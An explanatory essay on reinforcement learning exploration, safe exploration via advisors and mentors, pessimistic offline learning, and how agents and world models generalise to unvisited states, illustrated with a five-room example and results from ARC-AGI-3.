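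An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must carry out every plan infinitely often. Suppose it instead tries some plan exactly 50 times and never again, although it keeps getting opportunities. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the 51st try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both, so it would also give up the plan in that environment and miss the maximum reward at every opportunity, which an optimal agent cannot do. If each try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. The researchers prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

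The five-room building satisfies No Heaven, because the larder loop is worth at most 0.35 out of a maximum of 1. An agent of this kind will therefore eventually walk to C and open the door, even if the door is labelled "cellar".

The theorem does not cover agents that can rule out some environments in advance. Nor does it cover agents whose real environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, although Cohen and colleagues say that every existing asymptotically optimal agent tries everything even there. The theorem also puts no limit on how long an agent can survive, so the agent might last longer than matters in practice.

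The result seems to be a stronger objection to the standard than to exploration, because the standard requires the agent to act on the possibility that jumping off a cliff a 51st time might lead to paradise. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly didn't try, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

AIXI, the theoretical agent that the dogmatic prior can paralyse, is not asymptotically optimal. It readily stops exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown moment, which may never come, and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and their prior, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failure at step 100, the agent is about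 99% sure that the moment will never come. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops exploring.

### Asking someone who knows

An agent that cannot safely explore an unvisited state can ask for help. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action, which hands the current choice to an advisor. The agent then sees what the advisor did and where it led. The advisor can be mediocre in other respects, but the theorem requires it to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that it takes a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability.

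The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. From time to time it samples one and follows the best policy for it, as in ordinary posterior sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor.

Suppose the advisor in the building is a caretaker who knows every room. When the agent delegates in B, the caretaker sometimes opens the door. The agent can then open that door itself, since a sane advisor never enters a trap. In C the caretaker always walks past the door, so the agent never becomes sure that it is safe. The agent ends up on the larder loop and never learns that the cellar exists.

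The agent's loss, as a share of the available reward, shrinks roughly like (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). If the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows from ten thousand steps to a hundred million, the loss falls to a tenth of its value while the number of delegations rises only tenfold. But the bounds get much worse as the list of hypotheses grows, and the designer has to set up the algorithm for one particular discount factor.

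The biggest drawback of this approach is that it relies on an advisor. In an earlier essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy concedes that what it requires of the advisor is unrealistic for humans, even if the advisor has to be sane only in states where it is still reliable. The advisor must already know how to avoid any catastrophe, so the method is unsuitable when people want an AI to prevent catastrophes that they could not prevent themselves.

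Cohen and colleagues require less of the human but offer a weaker guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, either about the environment or about how the mentor behaves. Otherwise, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. In any computable environment, again with a limit on farsightedness, its chance of deferring goes to zero and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

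Mentee is guaranteed only to reach the mentor's level, though it may do better. Only its exploration is safe, so it could still fall into a trap by misjudging an action it takes for reward.

In one experiment, Mentee acted in a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. The comparison favours Mentee because the other agents had no mentor, but it is decent evidence that an agent can learn a lot from a mentor who knows only what to avoid.

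Kosoy's agent works only if the number of states is finite, so that it can eventually ask about all of them. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, reasoning that an agent in the real world never sees exactly the same state twice. Their agent stores every unfamiliar state in which it asked for help, together with the mentor's choice there. Before taking an action, it looks for a nearby stored state in which the mentor took that action, and if there is none, it asks the mentor.

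This relies on an assumption called "local generalization". If the mentor would take an action in one state, taking it in a similar state must be nearly as good as whatever the mentor would do there, and the gap can be at most proportional to the distance between the states. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should call for much the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the designer must describe the states so that the two spots are far apart.

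Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's loss relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time. The agent and mentor start in the same state and then act separately, so if the agent falls into a trap, its loss includes all the reward the mentor goes on to earn. The researchers believe this may be the first proof that an agent can do well while needing less and less help in an unknown world with infinitely many states, where mistakes may be permanent and the agent is never reset.

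The price rises steeply with n, the number of dimensions in the description of a state. Both bounds grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help would be:

| Dimensions | Over a million steps | Over a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
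| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With 100 dimensions, the agent has hardly become self-sufficient, partly because it learns only by asking and doesn't use the rewards it receives. Plaut and colleagues expect that a stock of earlier data would help a lot. Their agent also has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, and they call that a major open problem.

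### Widening the circle of safe actions

An agent without a mentor can start from a list of actions it knows are safe, learn what it can from them, and extend the list. Suppose the agent knows that walking is always safe and that its building follows one of two designs. In the first, a walk from A succeeds 80% of the time and the door in B leads to a larder. In the second, a walk from A succeeds half the time and the door in B leads to a cellar. Eight successes in ten tries favour the first design by about 7 to 1, and 80 in 100 would favour it by more than 200 million to 1. The agent can then add the door in B to its list before opening it. What it observes in the room behind the door may show that other doors are safe.

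This is how people usually deal with dangers they cannot safely test, and it shows that some priors with traps are learnable. The method works only if the designs differ in something the agent can test safely. If they were the same for walking and differed only at the door, the agent would have to keep walking its laps forever, however valuable the larder was.

Cohen and colleagues list several approaches to safe exploration, including two that limit where the agent may go. Under the first, the agent takes an action only if it can probably get back afterwards. Under the second, it takes an action only if that probably leads to a state similar to those it has seen. Both rules need an estimate of where an untried action leads, so they are only as good as the assumptions behind that estimate. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings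 so that exploring is nearly safe and a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the child grows up, it should be able to tell which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

### When the record is all there is

Sometimes the agent cannot explore at all. A hospital may have years of treatment records but no right to try treatments on patients to see what happens. Learning a policy from a fixed record is called offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, and what the learner can achieve depends on which state-action pairs the record covers.

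Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage by comparing the policy the learner would like to follow with the data. For a policy π, the coefficient is

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

where d^π(s,a) is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends on a pair, and μ(s,a) is the pair's share of the data. If the data come from the policy itself, the coefficient is 1. If the policy ever uses a pair that the data leave out, it is infinite.

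With the agent's 28 steps as the record and A as the starting point, the policy of always walking spends about 42% of its discounted time on the walk from A, which makes up 36% of the record. The ratio of these shares is about 1.18, and the ratios for the policy's other two state-action pairs are smaller, so its coefficient is about 1.18. The larder loop uses the door in B, which is not in the record, so its coefficient is infinite. If 1% of the record had been trips through that door and another 1% steps out of the larder, the loop's coefficient would have been about 30.

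Older theorems required the data to cover every policy well, which in this building would mean including a fall into the cellar. Rashidinejad and colleagues require the data to cover only the best policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this condition is necessary and sufficient for offline learning. If the coefficient that measures this coverage is finite, the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to it. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data.

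That is true in the worst case, but a particular record can still support an improvement. The 28 steps include two pointless tries of the door in A. A learner that kept the same mixture of actions would earn 0.327 from B, while one that stopped trying the door in A would earn 0.346.

The two buildings differ only in whether the door in B leads to a cellar or a larder, and they show why no method can overcome poor coverage. A learner that never opens the door loses nothing in the cellar building but 3.12 in the larder building. A learner that always opens it loses 0.35 in the cellar building and nothing in the larder building. Any compromise, such as tossing a coin or opening the door after a delay, loses at least 0.31 in one of the two.

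*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) proves a general lower bound on how much return an agent can lose when it learns only from a fixed dataset. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the best policy spends just 0.2% of its discounted time on state-action pairs missing from the data. Then there is an environment in which every offline method falls short of the best policy's return by at least about 1.1. That is roughly five times the most reward those pairs could give directly, because a missing pair can also affect what rewards the agent gets afterwards. Collecting more data in the same way would not reduce this loss, because the same pairs would still be missing.

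### R-MAX reversed

Optimism makes sense for an agent that can explore, because it will soon find out if an estimate is too high. An offline learner can't find this out before its policy is used. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example without states, in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data contain 990 tries of the good action and one try of each of ten bad ones. There is a 94% chance that at least one of those ten tries gave 1. If one did, a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the data will choose a bad action and get, on average, half the reward it could have.

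Their remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks with the number of tries. With N tries of an action, K actions in all and an allowed error probability of δ, the penalty is

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For δ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.07 for the good action and 2.24 for an action tried once. The good action scores 0.43, and a bad action that got lucky on its only try scores 1 − 2.24 = −1.24, so the learner chooses the good action.

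For an MDP, the learner subtracts a similar penalty from the estimated value of each state-action pair and then plans as usual. This method is called value iteration with a lower confidence bound. The penalty is the count bonus from exploration, subtracted instead of added. The loss of the resulting policy shrinks at least as fast as √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵N)), where S is the number of states, C* the coefficient of the best policy and N the size of the record. The method does not require the value of C*.

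The symmetry between pessimism and optimism is not perfect. In problems without states, if the data come mostly from someone who usually takes the best action, copying the most frequent action is far better than using the pessimistic penalty method. The loss from copying shrinks exponentially with the size of the record, and the penalty method cannot be as good as possible both on this kind of data and on more mixed data. This drawback disappears in problems with two or more states where actions have no long-term consequences.

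Kidambi and colleagues reverse R-MAX more literally with an algorithm called MOReL. It estimates a model from recorded transitions and marks a state-action pair as known only if it can guarantee that the estimate is accurate. Every unknown pair leads to an invented state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a large negative reward at every step. R-MAX also sends unknown pairs to an invented state, but that state gives the maximum reward. MOReL then looks for the best policy in its pessimistic model.

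Apart from small errors in the known rows, MOReL never overestimates how much reward a policy will earn, just as R-MAX never underestimates it. A plan that looks good in the pessimistic model will therefore be at least about as good in reality. With unlimited data and a perfect planner, the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. How far it falls short of the best policy depends on how soon the best policy would reach an unknown pair, because discounting makes an unknown pair a hundred steps away matter much less than one at the next step.

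In the building, MOReL treats the doors in B and C as unknown and cycles through A, B and C. It never enters the cellar, but it earns only 0.346 from B, where 3.46 was available. Whether this caution is worth the lost value depends on how much harm a bad outcome would do. People may want a doctor's assistant simply to match the doctors whose records it learned from. But if an agent could recover from one bad outcome, the same caution may needlessly lose nine tenths of the value.

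Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated walking and hopping robots, with five datasets for each. It had the best score in 12 of the 20 cases, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. A planner with the same kind of model but no pessimism did surprisingly well at first, often matching earlier methods. With three of the robots, its performance could drop after a few hundred rounds of improvement, apparently because it had learned to exploit errors in the model.

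MOReL's scores depended heavily on the quality of the recorded data. Its hopper scored 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with the same amount of data from random actions. The four-legged "ant" scored 3,663 and 1,001, respectively.

Both forms of pessimism remain in use, with many variations. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL, which cuts off unknown state-action pairs, with MOPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward. A cut-off needs a threshold, and a pair that just misses it is treated as worthless even if the data on it look excellent. A penalty lets the agent use such a pair if the expected return is high enough. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cut-off and shows that its planner is equivalent to one in a pessimistic model like MOReL's, except that reaching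 an unknown pair ends the episode with no further reward instead of bringing a large negative reward.

These guarantees are clearest when the states fit in a table. When there are too many states for a table, the learner has to estimate values from a description of each state, and coverage alone may not be enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that good coverage is insufficient for efficient learning even if the learner's candidate value functions include the correct one.

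*A Tutorial* (2025) explains why offline learning is hard when the record covers only the features, the numbers that describe each state. In ordinary prediction problems, a record in which these numbers vary enough usually allows accurate estimates. But an offline learner never observes the value it is trying to predict. It has to base each estimate on its own estimate for the next step, so errors can multiply. In the worst case, the number of samples needed is at least proportional to (d/2)^H, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in an episode. For ten features and 20 steps, (d/2)^H is about 95 trillion.

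## What lets an agent predict transitions it has never made?

The agent in the five rooms has opened only the door in A, which led back to A both times. It could conclude that doors always lead back to the room they are in. This rule fits the record and fills both empty rows without another visit, but both predictions are wrong because those doors lead to the larder and the cellar. The rule "every door except A's leads somewhere new" fits the record just as well and happens to be right.

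An agent that treats the rows of its table as independent would adopt neither rule, so it needs an assumption that links untried actions to tried ones. A good assumption can save a huge number of visits, but a false one can leave the agent confidently wrong about states it has never visited.

### States made of parts

Suppose the building also has ten lamps, and the agent carries a remote control with a button for each. A state now consists of a room and the settings of the ten lamps, so there are 5 × 2^10 = 5,120 states. With 12 actions (walk, door and ten buttons), the table has 61,440 rows, and trying each once would take at least that many steps.

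A factored model divides the state into parts and assumes that each part depends on only a few others. Here the agent might assume that its next room depends only on its current room and on whether it walks or takes the door, and that each lamp depends only on its own setting and its own button. It then has 30 rows to learn, ten for the rooms and two for each lamp. At 1,000 tries per row, it needs 30,000 tries instead of 61 million. Once the agent knows where the walk from B leads with the lamps off, it can predict that walk for all 1,024 lamp settings, and can plan routes through thousands of states it has never visited.

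Suppose the door in A leads back to A only while lamp seven is off, and otherwise leads to a garden. If the lamp has always been off, the factored model predicts that the door leads back to A regardless of the lamps, and no recorded transition contradicts this. If the lamp has been on half the time, the agent sees the door lead to the garden on half its tries and treats the outcome as random. It can discover the mistake by comparing tries with the lamp on to tries with it off, if it recorded the lamp's state each time.

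### Places that work alike

A robot that cleans a hotel with 500 rooms may want to know how often its wheels slip on the carpet. If the carpet is the same everywhere, the robot can learn as much about every room from 1,000 tries spread over the hotel as from 1,000 tries in each room, which would be 500,000 tries in total. It can also estimate the slip rate in rooms it has never entered.

The agent in the building could do the same with its walks. It has walked 26 times from A, B and C and reached the next room 24 times, so if it assumed that walking is equally reliable everywhere, it would estimate a 92% chance of success. That is too high for A, where the true chance is 80%, and too low for B and C, where walking always works. More laps would not correct these errors, because the pooled estimate would approach an average of the three rooms' success rates.

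However, more laps would reveal that the assumption is false. Both failures so far happened in A, which would occur by luck about 14% of the time if the three rooms were alike. With ten times as much data and 20 failures, all in A, that chance would fall below one in a hundred million. But the agent can't check whether the pooled estimate holds for the larder, because it has never walked from there.

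### Nearby situations, similar results

Some assumptions link states by distance rather than by similarity. Suppose the floor of a 100-metre corridor becomes gradually more slippery, and the agent assumes that the chance of slipping changes by at most 0.01 per metre. If it tests the floor at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 metres, no spot is more than 10 metres from a tested one, so it can estimate the chance of slipping anywhere in the corridor to within 0.1, apart from sampling error. A puddle one metre wide at the 40-metre mark would break the assumption, and the agent would wrongly expect ordinary floor there.

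The saving is much smaller when states have many dimensions. Five test points along each of ten dimensions make 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations. This is largely why the agent in Plaut et al. needs much more help from its mentor as the number of dimensions grows.

Linearity is a stronger assumption, and it lets an agent predict transitions further from those it has experienced. Suppose a robot pushes a trolley with strength 1 and it rolls 2 metres, then with strength 2 and it rolls 4. If distance is a linear function of strength, these two pushes are enough to predict the result of any other. A push of strength 10 will send the trolley 20 metres, although the robot has never pushed nearly so hard.

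Small measurement errors grow as the robot extrapolates along the line. If each measurement could be 10 centimetres off, the prediction for a push of 10 could be 1.7 metres off. A wall 7 metres away would cause a much larger error, stopping the trolley 13 metres short of the prediction, even though both of the robot's pushes fit the line perfectly. An agent that assumed only smoothness would have given a wide range for such a hard push, and could have recognised from that range that it was guessing.

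### Short programs as hypotheses

The most general approach is to treat the whole environment as a program and to favour short programs, as AIXI's prior does. "All doors lead back" is a short program, and each exception makes it longer. Suppose each exception adds 6 bits and every extra bit halves a program's prior probability. A rule with one exception then has 1/64 the prior probability of the plain rule.

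The tries of A's door eliminate the plain rule "all doors lead somewhere new". Leaving out programs with two or more exceptions, four remain:

| Program | Length | Probability after A's door led back |
|---|---|---|
| All doors lead back | 8 bits | 95.5% |
| All lead back, except B's | 14 bits | 1.5% |
| All lead back, except C's | 14 bits | 1.5% |
| All lead somewhere new, except A's | 14 bits | 1.5% |

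The agent is therefore 97% sure that the door in B leads back, though it has never tried that door. If the rule were true, the agent would not have needed to try any other door, however many the building had. But the true program is in the last row, and the agent gives it a probability of 1.5%.

This agent can recover quickly. If it opens the door in B and finds the larder, only the second and fourth programs remain possible, and they are equally likely. The chance that C's door also leads back then drops from 97% to 50%.

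The agent also has some reason to open the door. Returning to B takes only one step, so opening the door is worthwhile if the agent thinks a new room would have an average value above about 1.5, out of a possible 10. The agent described earlier, which was certain that all doors behave alike, saw no reason to open it. If a designer rounds the 3% doubt down to zero, the agent loses its only route to the larder.

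### Filling in a map from scattered steps

Assumptions about space are especially useful for predicting untried transitions. Suppose a house has square rooms in neat rows. The study is north of the hall, the library is east of the study, and the kitchen is east of the hall. Someone who has made those three moves can predict that going north from the kitchen leads to the library, because on a grid, going east then north ends in the same place as going north then east.

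He, Daigle and Bashivan (2026), in *Building Spatial World Models from Sparse Transitional Episodic Memories*, trained neural networks to make inferences like this. Their Episodic Spatial World Model receives a store of single transitions, in no particular order and not necessarily from one journey. It also receives a query, which is a transition missing its starting state, action or end state. The model then predicts the missing part.

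The simplest environment, an open arena, has 19 locations in a honeycomb pattern, with up to six moves from each. The store holds only 18 of the 84 possible transitions, the smallest number that can connect 19 locations. In principle, anyone who knows the geometry can predict the other 66, because the 18 links fix where every location lies relative to the others. A harder environment has 36 locations and a wall of random shape, and there the store holds at most 36 of 180 transitions. The researchers also hid part of each of these rooms, so that some queries had no answer, and gave the network an "I don't know" option.

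In training, the network met a freshly generated room each time, with the states shuffled among the locations. There are more than 10^33 possible rooms, so it could not succeed by memorising them. These are the results of one version, a transformer with four layers, in rooms with new wall shapes:

| Query | Starting state | Action | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition in the store | 90.5% | 87.0% | 100% |
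| Transition not in the store | 87.5% | 88.8% | 90.3% |
| Unsolvable (correct answer: "I don't know") | 82.7% | 90.5% | 81.8% |

A random guess would get a state right about 3% of the time and an action about 17% of the time. The network was nearly as accurate about links it had never been shown as about those in its store. A plain table would have had no entry for the links it had never been shown.

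An agent that assumes every environment has the same spatial structure can fail when structures vary. The researchers compared their model with an adapted Tolman–Eichenbaum Machine, a model of memory in the brain that keeps one spatial template for all environments and attaches new observations to it. The adapted network did worse than the best versions of their model in the open arena and failed in rooms with varying walls, where no single template is right. Their model still did well when trained on the same continuous journeys as the adapted network, so the difference most likely comes from the design of the two networks.

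When the store contains two patches of a room with no transition between them, geometry alone may not determine their relative position. If the outline of a patch matches part of the room's boundary, the network places it there. If both patches include a collision with an obstacle, the network lines them up along a straight wall, because most walls in its training were straight. It then tends to answer with the neighbours it has inferred rather than "I don't know". This is a reasonable guess in rooms like those it was trained on, but it could misplace a patch in a room whose wall turns a corner.

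He and colleagues also used the "I don't know" answers to explore. Their agent starts with an empty store and takes the available action for which the network gives the highest probability of "I don't know". When that probability is low for every action, the agent searches several steps ahead for a place where it is high. In 15 steps, this agent saw 96% as many locations as one that knew where all the obstacles were. An agent with a full store could also plan routes between any two locations, and it reached its target 96.8% of the time. After a new wall was added, the agent detected that its predictions were failing, deleted the outdated transitions and explored again. It then succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 56% for an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in the original room.

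The network can predict links it has never travelled because it was trained on thousands of other rooms. When He and colleagues trained it on arenas with 19 locations and tested it on arenas with 37, it got 90% of actions right but only 55% of end states. It also had to learn when to answer "I don't know", which was the purpose of 17% of the queries in rooms with walls. These results are strong evidence that an agent with the right assumptions can fill in most of a map from very few steps, and that it can learn those assumptions from experience elsewhere. They give little reason to expect the same accuracy in a building with a different kind of layout.

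### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the assumptions for itself. It is a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation previewed in 2025 and launched in March 2026. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press arrow keys, click on a square, or both. In the preview, the only sign of success was the start of the next level.

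The program in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) relies mostly on a stored graph of the states it has visited and the actions it has tried in each. If the current state has untried actions, it tries one. Otherwise, it takes the shortest known route to a state that has some. The preview games involved no chance, so trying each action once in each state is enough.

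Clicking makes this much harder, because a click can land on any of 4,096 squares. A game allowed at most 96,000 steps, enough to try every click in just 23 states. The program therefore does assume some structure. It divides the picture into patches of a single colour and treats each patch as one possible click, assuming that all of its squares work alike. It also ignores anything that looks like a status bar, since a counter showing the steps left would make almost every step a new state. This is a small factored model, but it isn't quite accurate, because the level restarts when the counter reaches zero, so an action that normally moves a piece can instead send the player back to the beginning.

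In eight-hour runs, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels. With only 4,000 steps per game, it solved 19, while a random player solved 9. It did badly on the later levels of two games, which had too many states to search. Rudakov and colleagues say the program would also fail in games with chance events or hidden information.

The official evaluation also exposed a bug. If an action restarted the level, the program did not mark it as tried. When such an action was the nearest one left to test, the program took it, restarted the level and went straight back to it, and could repeat this forever.

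*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) describes how the language model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. The model wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested.

An agent can often learn a rule in far fewer actions than it needs to fill a table of transitions. In a simple invented game, arrow keys move a block around a floor of 100 squares, so the agent must try each of the four arrows on every square to fill a 400-row table. It might need perhaps five tries to guess the rule "the block moves one square in the direction of the arrow unless a wall is in the way", which it can then use to predict all 400 transitions.

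Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With a harness that preserves its reasoning from step to step and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9%. At the same setting for how much the model reasons, it scored 54.8% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its best score with the standard harness, at a different reasoning setting, was 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large effect of the same kind for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that forgets why it believes a rule, or which alternatives it has excluded, presumably has to work some of that out again.

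The rules an agent infers can be wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, examined 160 games by two earlier models, both of which had scored below 1%. One common failure was called "True Local Effect, False World Model". The agent that has opened only A's door makes this mistake if it is right about that door but infers the wrong rule from it. In other games, a model settled on a wrong idea and did not abandon it.

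Several later systems guard against this by testing their rules against past transitions. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan inside it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system, Retrodict, which must reproduce the recorded history with a proposed rule before it uses any actions on that rule. Retrodict scored 99.9% on the public games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller agent that runs without internet access on limited hardware. It tests guesses with short bursts of actions and records which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition.

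Checking a rule against the recorded transitions takes little compute and removes many bad rules, but a bad rule such as "doors always lead back" would still pass. The agent can expose it only by taking an action for which that rule and the alternatives predict different outcomes. ARC Prize's games suit this method well because a player who makes a fatal mistake can usually restart the level. ARC Prize builds the games from basic concepts and confirms that people can solve them, so there is always a fairly simple set of rules to find. The scores are therefore strong evidence that current models can find such rules, but weaker evidence about how they would perform in environments without them.

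The preview scores and the 2026 scores are not comparable because they use different metrics. Rudakov and colleagues counted solved levels and used the number of actions only to break ties. According to Zeng and colleagues, the 2026 metric compares the number of actions on each level with that of people playing for the first time, and 100% means matching or beating them on every level. Dries Smit told the podcaster Tim Scarfe that his brute-force search, which had won the preview, did far worse once the organisers scored efficiency. A method that tries everything is bound to suffer from that change. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December 2026 with a harness adapted to it.

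### What a capable agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals must have learned a world model. Under those conditions, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently without learning another one.

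Their environment is an MDP without rewards. A goal is a series of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the length of the longest series. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a repair step by step or else find an engineer. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that its choices then determine every transition probability P to within

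$$\bigl|\hat P-P\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the walk from A to B, where P is 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must encode the probability to within 0.06 at a depth of n = 101, and to within 0.006 at n = 10,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode it accurately if it can pursue long enough goals.

The proof uses a choice between two goals. Suppose the agent has to walk from A ten times, and each walk reaches B with probability P = 0.8. The agent can aim either for "at most r of the walks reach B" or for "more than r reach B", and its first action commits it to one of them. If r is 7, a perfect agent picks "more than 7", which has a 68% chance. If r is 8, it picks "at most 8", which has a 62% chance. An observer who sees the agent switch between 7 and 8 can conclude that P lies between about 0.74 and 0.84, without watching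 a walk. With a thousand walks, the range would be about 0.001 wide. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens the range.

This works only if the agent can return to A as often as the bet requires, so that its success depends on the ten walks alone. Richens and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can get from every state to every other. The agent cannot leave the cellar, so the theorem does not apply to the five rooms unless someone adds a way out.

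The bound also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If a step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping the agent through a trapdoor, the limit on the error at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so a competent agent could be unaware that the trapdoor exists. An agent that pursues only one-step goals need not encode any probabilities, only which action is most likely to reach a given state. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices.

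They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, with agents trained on random behaviour. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The recovered transition probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict. This is encouraging, although the environment was small and the agents' random experience had probably covered most of it.

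*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents whose choices can be random, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler bets are enough. For example, an agent that prefers "seven successful walks in a row" to "one failed walk", but not "eight in a row", reveals that the chance of success is between 0.797 and 0.812.

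The theorem also holds when the agent cannot fully see which state it is in, and even when all states look the same. Cifuentes attributes this to the goals, which refer to the true states and have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can do no better than wander at random until it has taken the required action often enough. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. It only needs to know which option is more likely to succeed. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could succeed without knowing the hidden states, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The extension is therefore less informative about real agents with poor sensors than it first appears.

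The theorem limits how general an agent with unvisited states can be. Suppose the two buildings that differ only in whether B's door leads to the larder or the cellar also have a staircase from the cellar to A. Starting in A, the agent can either walk first and bet that B's door leads to the larder, or take A's door first and bet that B's door leads elsewhere. If it has never opened B's door, its experience is the same in both buildings, so it makes the same choice in both. In one of them, it is certain to fail at a goal that a better-informed agent would be certain to achieve. It cannot open B's door before choosing, because its first action commits it to one of the bets.

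Many goals don't require this. An agent that has to reach the larder at some point, with no deadline, can choose its action in every room by tossing a coin and will get there with probability 1, as long as there are no traps. An agent that is competent only at goals involving the walk from A has to encode the 0.8 but doesn't need to encode anything about the doors, because the proof uses a separate small set of bets for each transition. So an agent's skill in the part of the world it knows is not evidence that it has a model of the rest.

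The theorem also doesn't show how the agent got its knowledge. An agent might win the bet about B's door because it had opened the door, because it had learned from other buildings how such doors behave, or because its assumption happened to be right. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's choices contain the transition probabilities, not that the agent uses them to plan.

They also describe a version for an agent that is competent according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. An observer can then use the same bets to recover what the agent believes. The agent that thinks all doors lead back would answer "B" for the door in B as readily as "0.8" for the walk from A. The observer would need to see the counts to find out which answer rests on experience.

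## Do neural world models know what they have not seen?

Many current world models keep no counts. They are neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers ("weights") that a training program tunes to fit the recorded data. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to find out how much experience a prediction is based on. Most of these methods work in some environments and fail in others.

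### Why the table gives out

Suppose the agent in the five rooms finds its way with a camera. The agent rarely gets the same picture twice, because the light changes or it stands in a slightly different spot. If every picture is a separate state, nearly every row in the table has a single visit, and the next picture needs a new row. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) points out that in large environments a state's count is almost always zero, so the count can't show how novel the state is.

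Because similar inputs usually give similar outputs, a neural network trained on enough laps can predict where the walk from B leads, even from a spot where the agent has never stood. But the network gives an output for every input, so for B and "door", which the agent has never tried, it returns probabilities in the same form as for B and "walk". The table had 0/0 in that row, which showed that there was no data, and an ordinary network has no equivalent.

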